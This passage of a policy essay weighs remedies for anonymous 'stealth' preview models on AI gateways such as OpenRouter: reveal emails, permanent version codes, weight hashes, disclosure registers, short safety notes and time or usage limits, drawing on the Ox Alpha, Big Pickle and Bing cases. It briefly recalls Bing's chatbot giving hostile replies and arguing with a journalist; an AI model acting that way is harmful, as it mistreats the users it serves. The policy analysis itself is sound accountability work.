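OpenRouter already does part of the job of telling users whose model they used. Its page for Ox Alpha credited "a third-party model provider" during the preview and now names Z.ai and GLM-5.3-Flash. But a programmer who has finished a job has no reason to look at the page again. OpenRouter emailed users about how long Ox Alpha would be free, so it could also email them when a model's developer is revealed. On 26 August, such an email would have told programmers that their clients' code had gone to a company on the Entity List. They could then have warned their clients, though they could not have got the code back. The email would cost almost nothing, but OpenRouter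 could send it only after a reveal. Users of Big Pickle would still be waiting for one unless a rule forced its developer to come forward. Such a rule would also stop developers from quietly dropping a model that did badly.

Yusuf Mehdi's post about Bing on 14 March 2023 reached people who followed technology news. A notice inside Bing could have told users in India that month about something Microsoft at first denied when a former OpenAI employee raised it in June 2024.

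The developer of a preview model could label every answer with a permanent version identifier, a code that stands for one exact set of weights and settings and is never reused. OpenAI's dated model names are the nearest precedent. A random code would not reveal who the developer is. The developer would have to keep old versions and issue a new code after every change, which would be a nuisance during a week of rapid fixes but not a large expense.

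This remedy would have helped most with Bing. If Deepa Gupta's complaint had included such a code, Microsoft's support staff could have looked up the product, and Microsoft could later have established whether GPT-4 wrote the reply. A code would also have made it possible to check whether OpenAI's system card covered the version that argued with Kevin Roose. For Ox Alpha, Z.ai could have published a hash of the weights during the preview, and anyone who later downloaded GLM-5.3-Flash could have checked the released files against it. A match would show that Z.ai had those weights during the preview, but not that its servers were running them.

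OpenRouter already knows every stealth developer's name but keeps it confidential, so the missing piece is a duty to give the name to someone with a credible claim of harm. The EU's product liability directive contains a version of this duty, with a one-month deadline. New York will hold a register of large developers from 2027, but not of their codenames. If OpenRouter decides who gets the name, it has to judge complaints against companies whose business it wants, and a rival could invent an injury to learn who made a model. A government register would avoid that conflict of interest, but officials would hold information that could move share prices.

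A one-month disclosure deadline would have helped anyone harmed by Big Pickle, but not Ox Alpha's users, who had the name in six days. Bing's users knew which companies were involved, so a register would have been useful only if it recorded the model behind each trial. With such a record, an Indian regulator could have immediately contradicted Microsoft's June 2024 denial.

SB 53's transparency report is a good template for a short safety note on a preview because it doesn't have to name the frontier model. The note could list the tests the developer had run, the known faults and an address for complaints, which the gateway would forward to the developer. Writing it would take a few hours if the developer had already run the tests, but would otherwise delay the preview. Readers might not trust the note because they couldn't judge an unnamed developer's record. The gateway would therefore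 have to confirm that the test results existed, a responsibility OpenRouter avoids in its current terms.

Outside testers can't easily fill the gap, because OpenRouter allows attempts to break a model's safeguards only for research and with written approval, which often takes up to five business days. A researcher who applied on Ox Alpha's first day might not have received an answer until 27 August, the day after the reveal. A note would at least have told the programmer whether anyone had tested how safely the model acts on live systems. In Bing's case, a note could have warned of hostile replies only if someone had first looked for complaints from India, which the duty to list known faults might have prompted.

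OpenRouter's licence describes previews as limited in time but gives no number of days. The AI Act generally limits real-world tests of high-risk systems to six months, which can be extended once by the same length. A 30-day limit on previews would require the developer to claim the model or withdraw it by the end of that period. The limit for Big Pickle would have expired on 18 December 2025, and Microsoft would have had to name GPT-4 in Bing by 9 March 2023, five days earlier than it did. Ox Alpha would have been unaffected. A developer could also restart the 30 days by relisting the same model under a new codename.

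Exposure depends on how much a model is used as well as how long it is available. Ox Alpha processed about 23 trillion tokens in six days, so at its average rate a limit of one trillion would have ended the preview after just over six hours. Far fewer programmers would have run its code on their clients' systems, but Z.ai could not have tested its servers under heavy load.
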